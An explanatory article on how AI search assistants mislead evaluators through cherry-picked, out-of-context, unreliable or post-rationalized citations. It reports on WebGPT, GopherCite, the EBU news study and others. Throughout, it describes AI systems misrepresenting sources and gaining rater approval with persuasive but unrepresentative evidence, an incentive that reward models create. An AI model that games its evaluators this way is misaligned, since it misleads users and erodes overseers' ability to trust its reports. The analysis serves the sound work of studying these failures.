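# How cherry-picked, out-of-context and unreliable evidence misleads evaluators of AI answers

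## Judging an AI answer by the evidence attached to it

Many AI systems, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Perplexity, can search the web before they answer a question. Such a retrieval system fetches documents, writes an answer and attaches citations, which link to the pages behind the answer and sometimes quote them. A claim is a single statement in the answer that can be true or false, and a passage is the part of a source document that the system offers as evidence for a claim. An evaluator is anyone or anything that judges the answer. This is often the end user, but it can also be a rater, a person whom a company pays to judge or compare AI answers, usually to produce training data, or a model judge, a language model that grades answers in a person's place.

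The passages save the evaluator from having to find and read the relevant literature, which takes time and often expertise. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested how well experts check claims in deep research reports, the long cited reports that some AI systems write after many searches. Verifying one claim from such a report can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists, generated reports on questions from the specialists' own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the sentences to check. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. AI agents then proposed verdicts along with evidence, and the specialists only had to decide whether each proposal was better than the existing rationale. After four rounds, their accuracy was 90.9%. Some of that gain presumably comes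 from the agents, which grew more capable from round to round, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of being given evidence. It does suggest that experts are much better at weighing evidence than at finding it under time pressure.

Two early systems used this idea in training. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that browsed the web through text commands and had to collect quotations as it went. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Both teams wanted to make raters' work easier. Nakano and colleagues argued that raters can judge how well a set of sources supports a claim much more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can judge the claim itself, which may be technical, subjective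 or vague.

However, the evaluator did not choose the passage. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that users rely on citations as evidence and rarely verify the cited pages. OpenAI had already warned in its announcement of WebGPT that citations make an answer seem authoritative, which can hide basic errors.

### How a retrieval system makes a cited answer

Suppose a user asks whether magnesium helps people sleep. (The magnesium details that follow are invented.) Misleading evidence can enter at each step between the question and the cited answer.

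The search query comes first, and it can make the evidence one-sided before the system has read any documents. WebGPT wrote its own queries, while GopherCite forwarded the user's question to Google. In both cases, the wording affects the results. For example, "why does magnesium improve sleep" tends to bring up pages that assume it does. Nakano and colleagues observed that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question.

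The search engine then returns a pool of results, perhaps a hospital page, the abstract of a clinical trial and the blog of a shop that sells supplements. Unreliable sources enter at this stage. GopherCite passed documents to the model regardless of their source. Seo and colleagues asked ten models from five providers 11,200 real questions. In the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, blogs and social media made up 29.2% of the sources and company pages 21.1%, against 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research. Differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variance in citation quality. They interpret this as evidence that the search system matters more than the model, though with so few models per provider the two effects are hard to separate. The pool may also contain pages that somebody published so that AI systems would retrieve and cite them, a practice known as seeding.

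The system chooses its passages from the pool. It cherry-picks when it presents evidence for a claim and omits available evidence against it, for example by citing the one trial with a positive result and leaving out a review that found no effect. A system can also choose the same evidence more than once. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had already passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited links traced back to one common origin, so a reader who counted links would wrongly see corroboration.

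Next the system extracts a quotation. Both early systems guarded against invented wording at this step. WebGPT's quote command saved an extract only if the words occurred on the current page, and GopherCite could restrict the model's output to exact strings from the retrieved document. Neither safeguard controls where the quotation starts or ends. If the trial abstract reads "participants on magnesium fell asleep sooner, but the difference was within the range of chance", a quotation that stops at the comma is accurate word for word but turns an inconclusive result into a positive one. This is a decontextualized quotation, one that has lost a negation, hedge, attribution or condition that changes its meaning. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of loss in open-source deep research systems, using a model judge to check whether each source document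 fully supported the snippet extracted from it. The judge rated 3.8% of snippets in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent as not fully supported.

Last comes the writing, where a claim can outrun its passage. "Older adults in one trial fell asleep sooner" turns into "magnesium improves sleep". One might picture the model reading the evidence and then drawing a conclusion from it, but GopherCite generates text in the opposite order:

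P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The model first writes an answer from the question and the retrieved documents, then selects a quotation to go with it. Menick and colleagues state that nothing in their method guarantees that the quotation is the reason for the claim.

Deep research systems add more writing steps between the sources and the final report. In AI-Q, a searcher condenses the retrieved pages, a researcher turns the searcher's output into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked a sample of sentences from each component against that component's own inputs. They found mistakes in 62.0% of sentences in the searcher's summaries of several documents, 70.8% in the researcher's notes and 30.9% in the orchestrator's text. They traced 84.7% of the errors in the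 finished reports to the orchestrator. These figures come from twenty research tasks and a model judge that matched human verdicts on 76% of fifty test sentences, and they count missing citations as mistakes along with invented facts. Even so, the low error rate for snippets suggests that rewriting source text introduces many more errors than excerpting it.

### Raters, preferences and the reward model

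What raters accept also shapes what later systems write. To train WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues showed raters two answers to the same question, each with its references, and asked which was better. They collected about 21,500 such comparisons. From most of these they trained a reward model, a model that predicts which answer people will prefer. It reads a question and an answer with its references and returns a single number. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

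1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%.

Developers can use such scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the system writes many answers and shows only the one with the highest score. With 64 candidates per question, people preferred WebGPT's selected answer to an unselected one 68% of the time. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to train the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. GopherCite used both methods, with a reward model trained on 33,242 rated pairs.

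GopherCite's reward model was given the quotation the system had chosen but not the rest of the document, because Menick and colleagues wanted its input to match what a human user would see. This design is reasonable, but it means that omitted evidence cannot lower the score, whether it is a qualification later in the quoted sentence or a review that found no effect. Raters in the WebGPT project were in much the same position, because they did not have to do their own research. The training signal therefore favours passages that look convincing, whether or not they are fair. Nakano and colleagues say their own procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find persuasive. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and concluded that citations would eventually not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy.

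It is less clear how far this had already happened in 2021. The early sign both texts cite is WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's premise, but a model could learn that from ordinary text without any pressure from raters. The argument about incentives holds either way, because it depends only on the information the reward model receives.

A model judge can now replace the raters in this loop. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to grade answers on a seven-level scale, which starts with whether a central claim has a relevant citation and ends with whether the answer deals properly with conflicting sources. The judge reads every document the search returned, including those the answer ignored, so it can lower the grade for omissions. They then used its grades as the only reward to train a model that wrote answers from a fixed set of retrieved documents. The average grade,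 as scored by a separate model, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. However, the grades measure how an answer uses its documents, not whether it is true, and the judge can't account for evidence that the search didn't return.

### Fabricated citations and misleading ones

Discussion of AI citations often focuses on fabricated references. A citation is fabricated if the source does not exist or does not contain the quoted words. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. Some were entirely invented. Others credited real authors with papers they never wrote, or still contained template text such as "Firstname Lastname".

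Fabrication is a serious fault, but it leaves a trace that software can look for. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, classed a link as hallucinated if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it from any date. By that test 3–13% of the links from ten models and agents had probably never existed. In a further experiment they gave three models a tool that runs this check, and the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. (For another 10–20% the tool could not decide, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.)

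No comparable test exists for a citation that is genuine but misleading. The page loads and contains any quoted words, but the evaluator still misunderstands what the evidence shows. *SemanticCite* (2025) lists several ways this happens in scholarly writing, including citations that drop a critical qualification or pick out some results while ignoring contradictory ones.

Misleading citations seem to be much more common than dead links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the stated facts. For the frontier models, links worked at least 94% of the time and pages were relevant at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the facts only 39–77% of the time. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers'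 software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and some of those sentences were probably not meant to rest on it.

Seo and colleagues call the pattern "verified misguidance". In their data, 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source, and 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The cited page usually supported the sentence fully or not at all, and subtler distortions were rarer.

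### Five questions for the evaluator

An evaluator who wants to rely on a citation has five things to establish. The magnesium example shows how each can go wrong.

| Question | What the evaluator must examine | How the magnesium answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Are the words really in the source? | The cited page | The quoted sentence appears nowhere on it |
| Do they mean the same in context? | The text around the quotation | The sentence goes on to say that the difference was within the range of chance |
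| Do they support the claim as worded? | The claim, word by word | The trial covered older adults, and the answer speaks of everyone |
| Can the source be trusted? | What others report about the source | The page belongs to a shop that sells magnesium |
| Is the passage representative of all the evidence? | Evidence that nobody attached | Larger trials found no effect |

The five questions are ordered roughly by how much effort they take to answer. A computer can answer the first by matching strings, and this verbatim check catches fabricated quotations. The second takes a few minutes with the page open. The third, about support, requires judging whether the passage, read in context, gives sufficient reason to accept the claim as worded. Even a supported claim can be false, as Menick and colleagues found when GopherCite drew on satire and fiction. For the fourth, the evaluator has to leave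 the page, and for the fifth, they have to look for counter-evidence, meaning evidence that makes the claim less likely.

A good result on one question is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Of the models that Seo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations and misrepresented the source in 42.3%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. An evaluator would therefore have ranked GPT-5 well ahead of Claude Haiku by checking only the quality of the sources, and far behind by checking only faithfulness to them. Neither check answers the fifth question. Huang and colleagues criticize the common practice of grading reports by their citations alone, because a page can fully support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

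## What a verified quotation does and does not establish

A verbatim check shows only that the system did not make up the quoted words. For the quotation to be a good reason to believe the claim, five conditions have to hold, one for each of the evaluator's questions:

1. The quoted words occur in the named source.
2. They mean the same in the source as they do on their own.
3. If the source's statement is true, it gives sufficient reason to accept the claim as worded.
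4. The source is reliable enough on the subject that its statement probably is true.
5. No available counter-evidence outweighs it.

Text matching can test only the first of these. Assessing context and support requires judgment, and assessing source and selection also requires information from outside the page.

Because all five conditions have to hold, small doubts about each add up. Let p₁ be the probability that the first condition holds, p₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on. Then

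P(all five hold) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each factor is 0.9 (a made-up figure), the product is 0.59. A successful verbatim check raises p₁ to 1, which raises the product only to 0.66. The product is the probability that the quotation justifies the claim, not the probability that the claim is true. A claim can be true even if its quotation is worthless, for instance when the model states a fact it learned in training.

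Developers sometimes apply text matching to units smaller than a sentence. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about machine learning papers and checks every number it reads from a table or figure against the characters on that page. This catches invented digits. As Chauhan points out, it can't catch a wrong value that appears elsewhere on the page, so a system that reported the control group's result as the treatment group's would pass.

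### One quotation, broken in four ways

In this invented example, an answer claims that ginger tea lowers blood pressure and quotes a trial report: "Participants who drank ginger tea had lower blood pressure after eight weeks." The quotation would be good evidence for the claim if a comparison group drank plain hot water and showed no change, the researchers had no commercial interest in the result, and other trials had similar results.

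The quotation would be out of context if the next sentence of the report were "The group that drank plain hot water improved by the same amount." It would still be accurate, but the trial would give no reason to credit the ginger with the improvement.

The original report would not support an answer claiming that ginger tea can replace blood pressure tablets, because the trial never compared the two.

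The source would be unreliable if the sentence quoted for the original claim came instead from the website of a company that sells ginger tea, and described a trial that nobody outside the company had seen.

The evidence would be cherry-picked if the sentence came from the original, carefully conducted trial but the answer omitted five larger trials that found no difference.

The quotation passes the verbatim check every time because its wording never changes. An evaluator who sees only the answer and the quotation has a fair chance of noticing the claim about tablets, and might notice the tea company if the interface names the source. Reading the quotation more carefully won't reveal the context and selection failures, because to this evaluator they look exactly like the good case.

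### GopherCite on TruthfulQA

DeepMind's tests of GopherCite show how much "supported" and "true" can differ. Menick and colleagues ran the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and had people rate the same answers in two ways.

In one set-up, raters saw each answer with its quotation and the page title, but not the web address. They judged whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable reply in a conversation) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The published instructions for this set-up warn raters that the answers come from an untrustworthy model. They also tell raters not to use Google or other outside tools, and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

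In the other set-up, raters saw the answer without its quotation, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers. They judged whether the answer was truthful, meaning it stated nothing false about the real world, and whether it was informative, meaning it offered potentially relevant information. "I don't know" counts as truthful but not informative.

| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
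|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, the underlying model, without quotations | not rated | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 candidate answers | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

Even if every truthful answer was rated supported and plausible, 36.9% of all the answers earned that rating without being truthful. That is more than three-fifths of the answers that raters accepted based on the quotation. Quotations also did little to make the answers more accurate, since GopherCite's combined score for truth and information was only one point higher than Gopher's. GopherCite was truthful less often than Gopher, probably in part because its developers trained it always to give a direct answer.

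In two of the published examples, raters marked GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, although the quoted passages, read strictly, do not support them. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage that reports the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The first passage reports an advertisement and the second describes a fictional world, which raters could have seen from the quotation and page title alone.

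Menick and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which concerns the rating process. The instructions referred to truth but had no rule for slogans, satire or fiction. Such cases were also missing from the training data, so the problem never came up in quality checks. The raters' comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true.

The second explanation is that a system that has to quote a source can't easily contradict a falsehood that nobody has denied in writing. There is probably no page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. But so many people believe the myth that we use only 10% of our brains that others have written articles debunking it. GopherCite quoted one of these and correctly answered that we use all of the brain. Where no such article exists, a false answer with a loosely related quotation can earn a better rating than a true answer with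 none.

Developers could probably fix the most obvious cases by telling raters that a slogan, joke or plot summary is not a statement of fact. The raters' comments suggest that they would have little trouble applying this rule, and they rejected one joke without it. Asked what the lines on your palm mean, GopherCite quoted a humorous article and answered that you are "a heartless pig". Raters marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported.

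However, stricter rating narrows the gap mainly by lowering the 59.3%. The answers stay the same until developers retrain the model on the new ratings, and even then it would have no true sentence to quote for claims like the one about Red Bull. It could decline to answer, as GopherCite does when the reward model's score falls below a chosen threshold. Declining would raise the share of truthful answers but not the share that are both truthful and informative.

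Instructions also can't supply missing information. The raters who judged truth had an answer key, while those who judged support had only a quotation and the title of its web page. If the quotation contained an honest mistake, a rater who was not allowed to search could catch it only by already knowing the answer. Menick and colleagues don't separate the failures into slogans, fiction and ordinary errors, so it is unclear how much of the gap clearer instructions would close. The gap is presumably smaller on everyday questions, which are less likely to invite a false answer.

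### Claims that no short quotation can establish

The Red Bull question had a true answer but nothing to quote in support of it. Menick and colleagues describe other claims that have this problem even when the evidence exists. One is "No US President was ever an AI researcher." Unless a source happens to say this outright, supporting it would mean listing the occupations of every president. Another is the claim that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". The evidence for or against it is spread across all the articles, so no single sentence from them can settle it.

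Sometimes a source itself states a negative or statistical claim, as when a medical review reports that it found no trials of a treatment. A system can quote that sentence, but the quotation doesn't show how the reviewers searched or what they might have missed, so the evaluator has to trust that they searched thoroughly.

Some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument that connects them, but GopherCite could attach only one quotation. When a claim is contested, a quotation can show that an expert holds a view, but not that other experts agree. For negative claims, Menick and colleagues suggest having a second AI system look for contrary evidence.

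Automated checks may skip negative claims. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a generator of synthetic tests for model judges, includes a prompt for checking an assistant's statements against a reference document. The prompt tells the model to ignore claims that something is absent or not the case unless the document directly contradicts them, on the grounds that absence can't be verified one claim at a time. This rule is sensible for a checker that sees only one document, but it can leave important claims unchecked. If the invented answer about ginger tea added that the tea has no known interactions with blood pressure tablets, and the document didn't mention interactions, the answer could get a perfect score without anyone having checked the sentence that matters most for the reader's safety.

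### Supported answers and correct answers in 2026

GopherCite dates from 2022, but the distinction between support and correctness still matters for current products. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google and collected its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote down what a good answer to each question should contain and which errors it should avoid.

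The researchers used a classifier, a model trained to sort items into categories, to judge whether the cited pages supported each statement. Of the 12,175 statements it could score, it classified 47.1% as supported. The classifier tended to be stricter than human coders, so the researchers corrected for this and estimated the true figure at 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

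A separate model graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria. How well an overview's citations supported it had essentially no relationship to its score for accuracy and completeness (the rank correlation was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

The study doesn't show that a supported statement is no more likely to be true than an unsupported one, because it compared whole overviews, not individual statements. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted, and only 11% were for stating something wrong. A page can fully support every sentence of an answer that omits the most important advice, and an unsupported sentence loses no points unless it conflicts with one of the criteria. Errors by the two automated graders would also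 hide a weak relationship, and on short, single-turn questions the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06. The study does show that an evaluator can't infer the overall quality of an overview from the quality of its citations.

Citations look better when claims are judged individually. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared claims in answers from chat assistants that search the web. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the cited pages scored highest for factual accuracy, and claims supported by pages it had retrieved but not cited scored slightly lower. Claims that no retrieved page supported, which may have come from the model's own memory, scored lowest. Supported claims therefore do seem somewhat more likely to be true.

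A verified quotation's value as evidence probably depends on what the model already knows. Chauhan's system checked its answers about machine learning papers against the text it had cited, but passing the check did not predict whether an answer was correct. The test was small, with 55 labelled development questions and 71 test questions. Chauhan also notes that the model may have seen the papers in training, in which case it could answer correctly without the cited text.

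Support is also worth less if the source is poor. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scored four assistants on whether sources backed their statements and on whether credible sources did. The two scores differed for every assistant. When Alibaba's Qwen Chat cited at least one source that wasn't credible, about 60% of the factual statements in the response relied on such sources.

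### Citations added after the answer

Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations for their result. The web pages may be outdated or inconsistent with medical consensus, the model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages, or it may write the answer first and then look for citations that fit. Their data can't distinguish between these. If the third explanation is right, the model would work somewhat like GopherCite, which generated its answer before choosing a quotation but had the retrieved documents available throughout.

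Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that confirms it and cites that document without having relied on it. The citation is correct but not faithful, which they call post-rationalization, and it looks the same as a faithful one.

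To test whether a model had relied on the document it cited, researchers took a few words from a cited statement, added them to the end of another document and ran the model again. A model that had relied on the original document should have no reason to cite the altered one. They tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. It cited the altered document 57% of the time when it had originally judged that document relevant but not cited it, and 12% of the time when the document was unrelated.

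Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one run, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

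They also added a control, which measures how often the model cites the same passage without the added words. The control matters most for passages that an answer already cites for a different sentence. Counting any citation, the model cited such passages 100% of the time without the added words and 79–90% of the time with them, so the high rate with the words is not evidence that they attracted citations. The main test avoids this problem by using passages that the model had retrieved but not cited for the claim. In that test, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text.

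These rates are far below 57%, but the control doesn't explain the difference, because in the main test the rate without added words was zero by design. The two studies used different models and answer formats. Wallat and colleagues also counted only the runs in which the model repeated its original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. Neither figure gives a general rate for AI citations.

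Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent interpretation of the test. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages provided, and the edited passage did contain some of the claim's words, so a model that cited it may have been following instructions. The researchers did not check by hand how many cases fit this description.

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None was measurably better than the original model, and one was about three percentage points worse on the web-text questions. The comparison would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so a smaller improvement is still possible. The agents had also been trained to search for themselves, but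 in this test they had to work from a fixed set of passages.

A system can cite a page that its model has never read. In an early version of Chauhan's system, one component chose four pages of each paper to show the model, which was then asked to locate the evidence. In 45 cases the right page was not among the four. The model was allowed to return nothing, but it named a location in 31 of these cases, and 24 of those locations were wrong. The seven correct locations were all tables or figures, which the model could find in a list of captions without seeing the page.

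If a passage supports a claim and its source is reliable, an evaluator who wants to know whether the claim is true needn't care whether the system found the passage before or after writing the claim. But the mere existence of a matching passage is weaker evidence when the system searches for backing for whatever it has written. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a system finds a matching passage for 95% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. An evaluator who initially thought a claim 50% likely to be true should then raise that to only about 61% on seeing a match. If the system found passages for just 10% of its false claims, the figure would be about 90%. Popular misconceptions are likely to be closer to the 60% case, because many web pages repeat them.

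## Reading the quotation in its original context

When comparing a quotation with the text around it, an evaluator should check whether the cut removed a negation, a hedge, an attribution, a date, a sign of irony, or a condition or population that limits the claim. Debaters who make such cuts on purpose are quote mining, but software also makes them, without any motive.

Five of the six examples below are real and come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For that report, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to check how AI assistants answer questions about the news.

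| What goes missing | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation (invented) | "We found no evidence that magnesium improves sleep" | "magnesium improves sleep" |
| Hedge | A US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths in the Myanmar earthquake | Gemini: the Survey had estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000" |
| Attribution | In an interview, the politician Alexandr Vondra praised NATO's security guarantees | Copilot, as plain fact: membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history" |
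| Condition or population | Of 219 weather disasters, researchers could investigate 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those | ChatGPT: climate change intensified 25 of the 219 events analyzed |
| Date | A BBC article from 2006 on bird flu | Copilot, in 2025: "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" |
| Irony | A satirical Radio France segment on Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute | Gemini quoted the segment's jokes in reply to a serious question |

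Most of these answers paraphrase their source, so they aren't strictly decontextualized quotations. But a quotation would leave out the same words, and the omission would be harder to notice because the quotation would still pass the verbatim check.

Gemini's "could" preserves some of the doubt about the earthquake but leaves out the model's estimate of about one in three. The weather example is much worse. In the source, climate change had intensified 86% of the disasters that anyone had examined closely. ChatGPT's version gives 11%, which suggests that climate change had little to do with most of them. Both 25 and 219 appear in the source, so a check that only matches numbers against the page would pass the sentence. People made a similar mistake for decades without AI when they cited a 1980 letter about addiction among hospital patients as if it covered people taking opioids at home.

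Readers can sometimes see that a quotation has been cut, because it starts in the middle of a sentence or stops at a comma. But nothing in "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" shows that the sentence is almost twenty years old, and a deadpan joke looks like any other statement.

### How software cuts a document

Many retrieval systems split each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long, and convert every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They convert each question the same way and fetch the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The model that writes the answer may receive only those chunks.

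How often does this separate a statement from its qualification? Suppose each chunk has *L* sentences, the chunks don't overlap, and the qualification comes *d* sentences after the statement. If the statement is equally likely to fall anywhere in its chunk, the probability that the two stay together is

(L − d) / L

for *d* smaller than *L*, and zero otherwise. With ten-sentence chunks, the system cuts off a qualification in the very next sentence 10% of the time, and one that comes five sentences later half the time. If the qualification is in a limitations section forty sentences further on, it is always cut off.

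Developers often make neighbouring chunks overlap to reduce this problem. If each chunk repeats the last *o* sentences of the one before, the probability that some chunk contains both sentences rises to (L − d) / (L − o), capped at 1. With an overlap of two sentences, some chunk always contains both if the qualification is in the next sentence, and the probability for the fifth sentence rises from 50% to about 63%. The overlap doesn't help if the qualification is in the limitations section. Even when a chunk contains both sentences, the system still has to fetch it rather than the neighbouring chunk that has only the first.

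Quoting a sentence on its own can also separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. Suppose a trial report says, "It halved the number of headaches," and the previous sentence shows that "it" is the older drug that the researchers used for comparison. An evaluator who reads only the quotation, beneath an answer about the new drug, will naturally think "it" means the new drug.

Ellipses are riskier still. Suppose a report states that "the tea had no measurable effect, while the exercise programme had a large effect". A system can join two fragments of this sentence to produce "the tea had … a large effect". Software that checks each fragment separately will accept the quotation, because both appear in the source.

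Search engines also remove context when they pass along a snippet, a short extract chosen because it matches the query, instead of the whole page. A system that has to keep its answers short will drop qualifications even when they are in the text it was given. Journalists in the EBU study found significant problems with missing context in 23% of Copilot's responses, compared with around 10% for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot wrote the shortest answers.

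### Negation in retrieval

Embeddings capture the subject of a text much better than they capture whether the text affirms or denies something. "Magnesium improves sleep" and "magnesium does not improve sleep" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings tend to be close together.

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2024) measured the effect in *NevIR*. They built pairs of documents that differ only by a negation and wrote two questions for each pair, each better matched by a different document. A retriever passed a pair only if it ranked the right document first for both questions. Random ranking would pass 25% of the pairs, and most of the retrievers they tested scored at or below that. Cross-encoders, which process the question and the document together, performed best. Systems that embed the two separately were among the worst, but they are popular because they are fast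 enough to search millions of documents.

*Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that large language models which rank a whole list of documents at once do better than the earlier systems, but still not as well as people.

Because the retriever scores a claim and its denial as nearly equivalent, a system looking for a passage to support "magnesium improves sleep" may well retrieve one that contradicts it. This does no harm if the writing model takes the whole passage into account. If the model extracts only the part that matches the claim, it makes the cut shown in the first row of the table.

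### How often news assistants alter quotations or omit context

For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

The journalists found significant problems with the accuracy of direct quotations in 12% of the 1,053 responses that contained them. The rate was 4% for Copilot, which quoted least, and 20% for Gemini. Some of the altered quotations kept the gist. For example, Perplexity changed a Birmingham union leader's complaint of "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but left the quotation marks in place. Others changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted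 it as saying that they "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a judgment on Turkey.

A verbatim check would have caught both of these, but it would have missed ChatGPT's misattribution of the phrase "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky. A Ukrainian minister had used the phrase about a minerals deal, and the cited article quoted it and named the minister as the speaker.

The journalists separately rated whether each response gave a non-expert enough context to understand the answer without being misled, and they found significant failures in 14% of responses. These failures include more than cut quotations. For example, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them. In another category, 6% of responses had significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact, which is closer to the loss of attribution described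 above. The categories overlap, so these percentages can't be added together, and none of them measures how often quotations were taken out of context.

The exact figures warrant caution. The rate of significant context problems ranged from 4% to 24% across broadcasters, probably in part because some journalists were stricter than others. The broadcasters also began each question with an instruction to use their own material where possible. The EBU suspects this instruction led Gemini to credit broadcasters with claims it had not taken from them.

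The BBC ran a smaller study in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. Among responses to the BBC's questions, the share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13%, and the share with problems of opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. Gemini accounted for much of the improvement in context, while Copilot stayed at about 24%. The two rounds used 362 and 237 responses, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some products in between, so the comparison is better evidence that these problems decreased than of how much they decreased.

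The assistants in the larger study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. Later tests are narrower or less well documented:

- A Polish readership research body repeated the study in Polish and presented its findings in January 2026. According to Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, the results were close to those in other languages and countries.
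- Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right but often incomplete, poorly sourced or lacking in context. Gemini and Claude, for instance, sometimes gave £8.86 as the current weekly allowance for asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025.
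- Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, tested eight of them on the US midterm elections. It found that they had attributed false statements to candidates, officials and observers "hundreds of times", as Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) relates. Infobae points out that the news agency behind the story did not report how many questions Forum AI had asked, so the count can't be converted into a rate.

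Factual accuracy on the news looks much better. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that the best of six chatbots correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about events the BBC had reported only hours before. But these questions don't test whether chatbots preserve a quotation's speaker and date, so the results don't show that their handling of context has improved at the same pace.

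### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

Scientific papers usually hedge their results more carefully than news articles do, so a summary of a paper can leave out more qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of abstracts and articles from leading journals, then compared how broadly each summary and its original stated the results.

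They counted three ways a summary can widen a conclusion. It can turn a result about a specific or quantified group into a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". It can change the past tense, which refers to the people in the study, to the present. Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation. The first was the most common.

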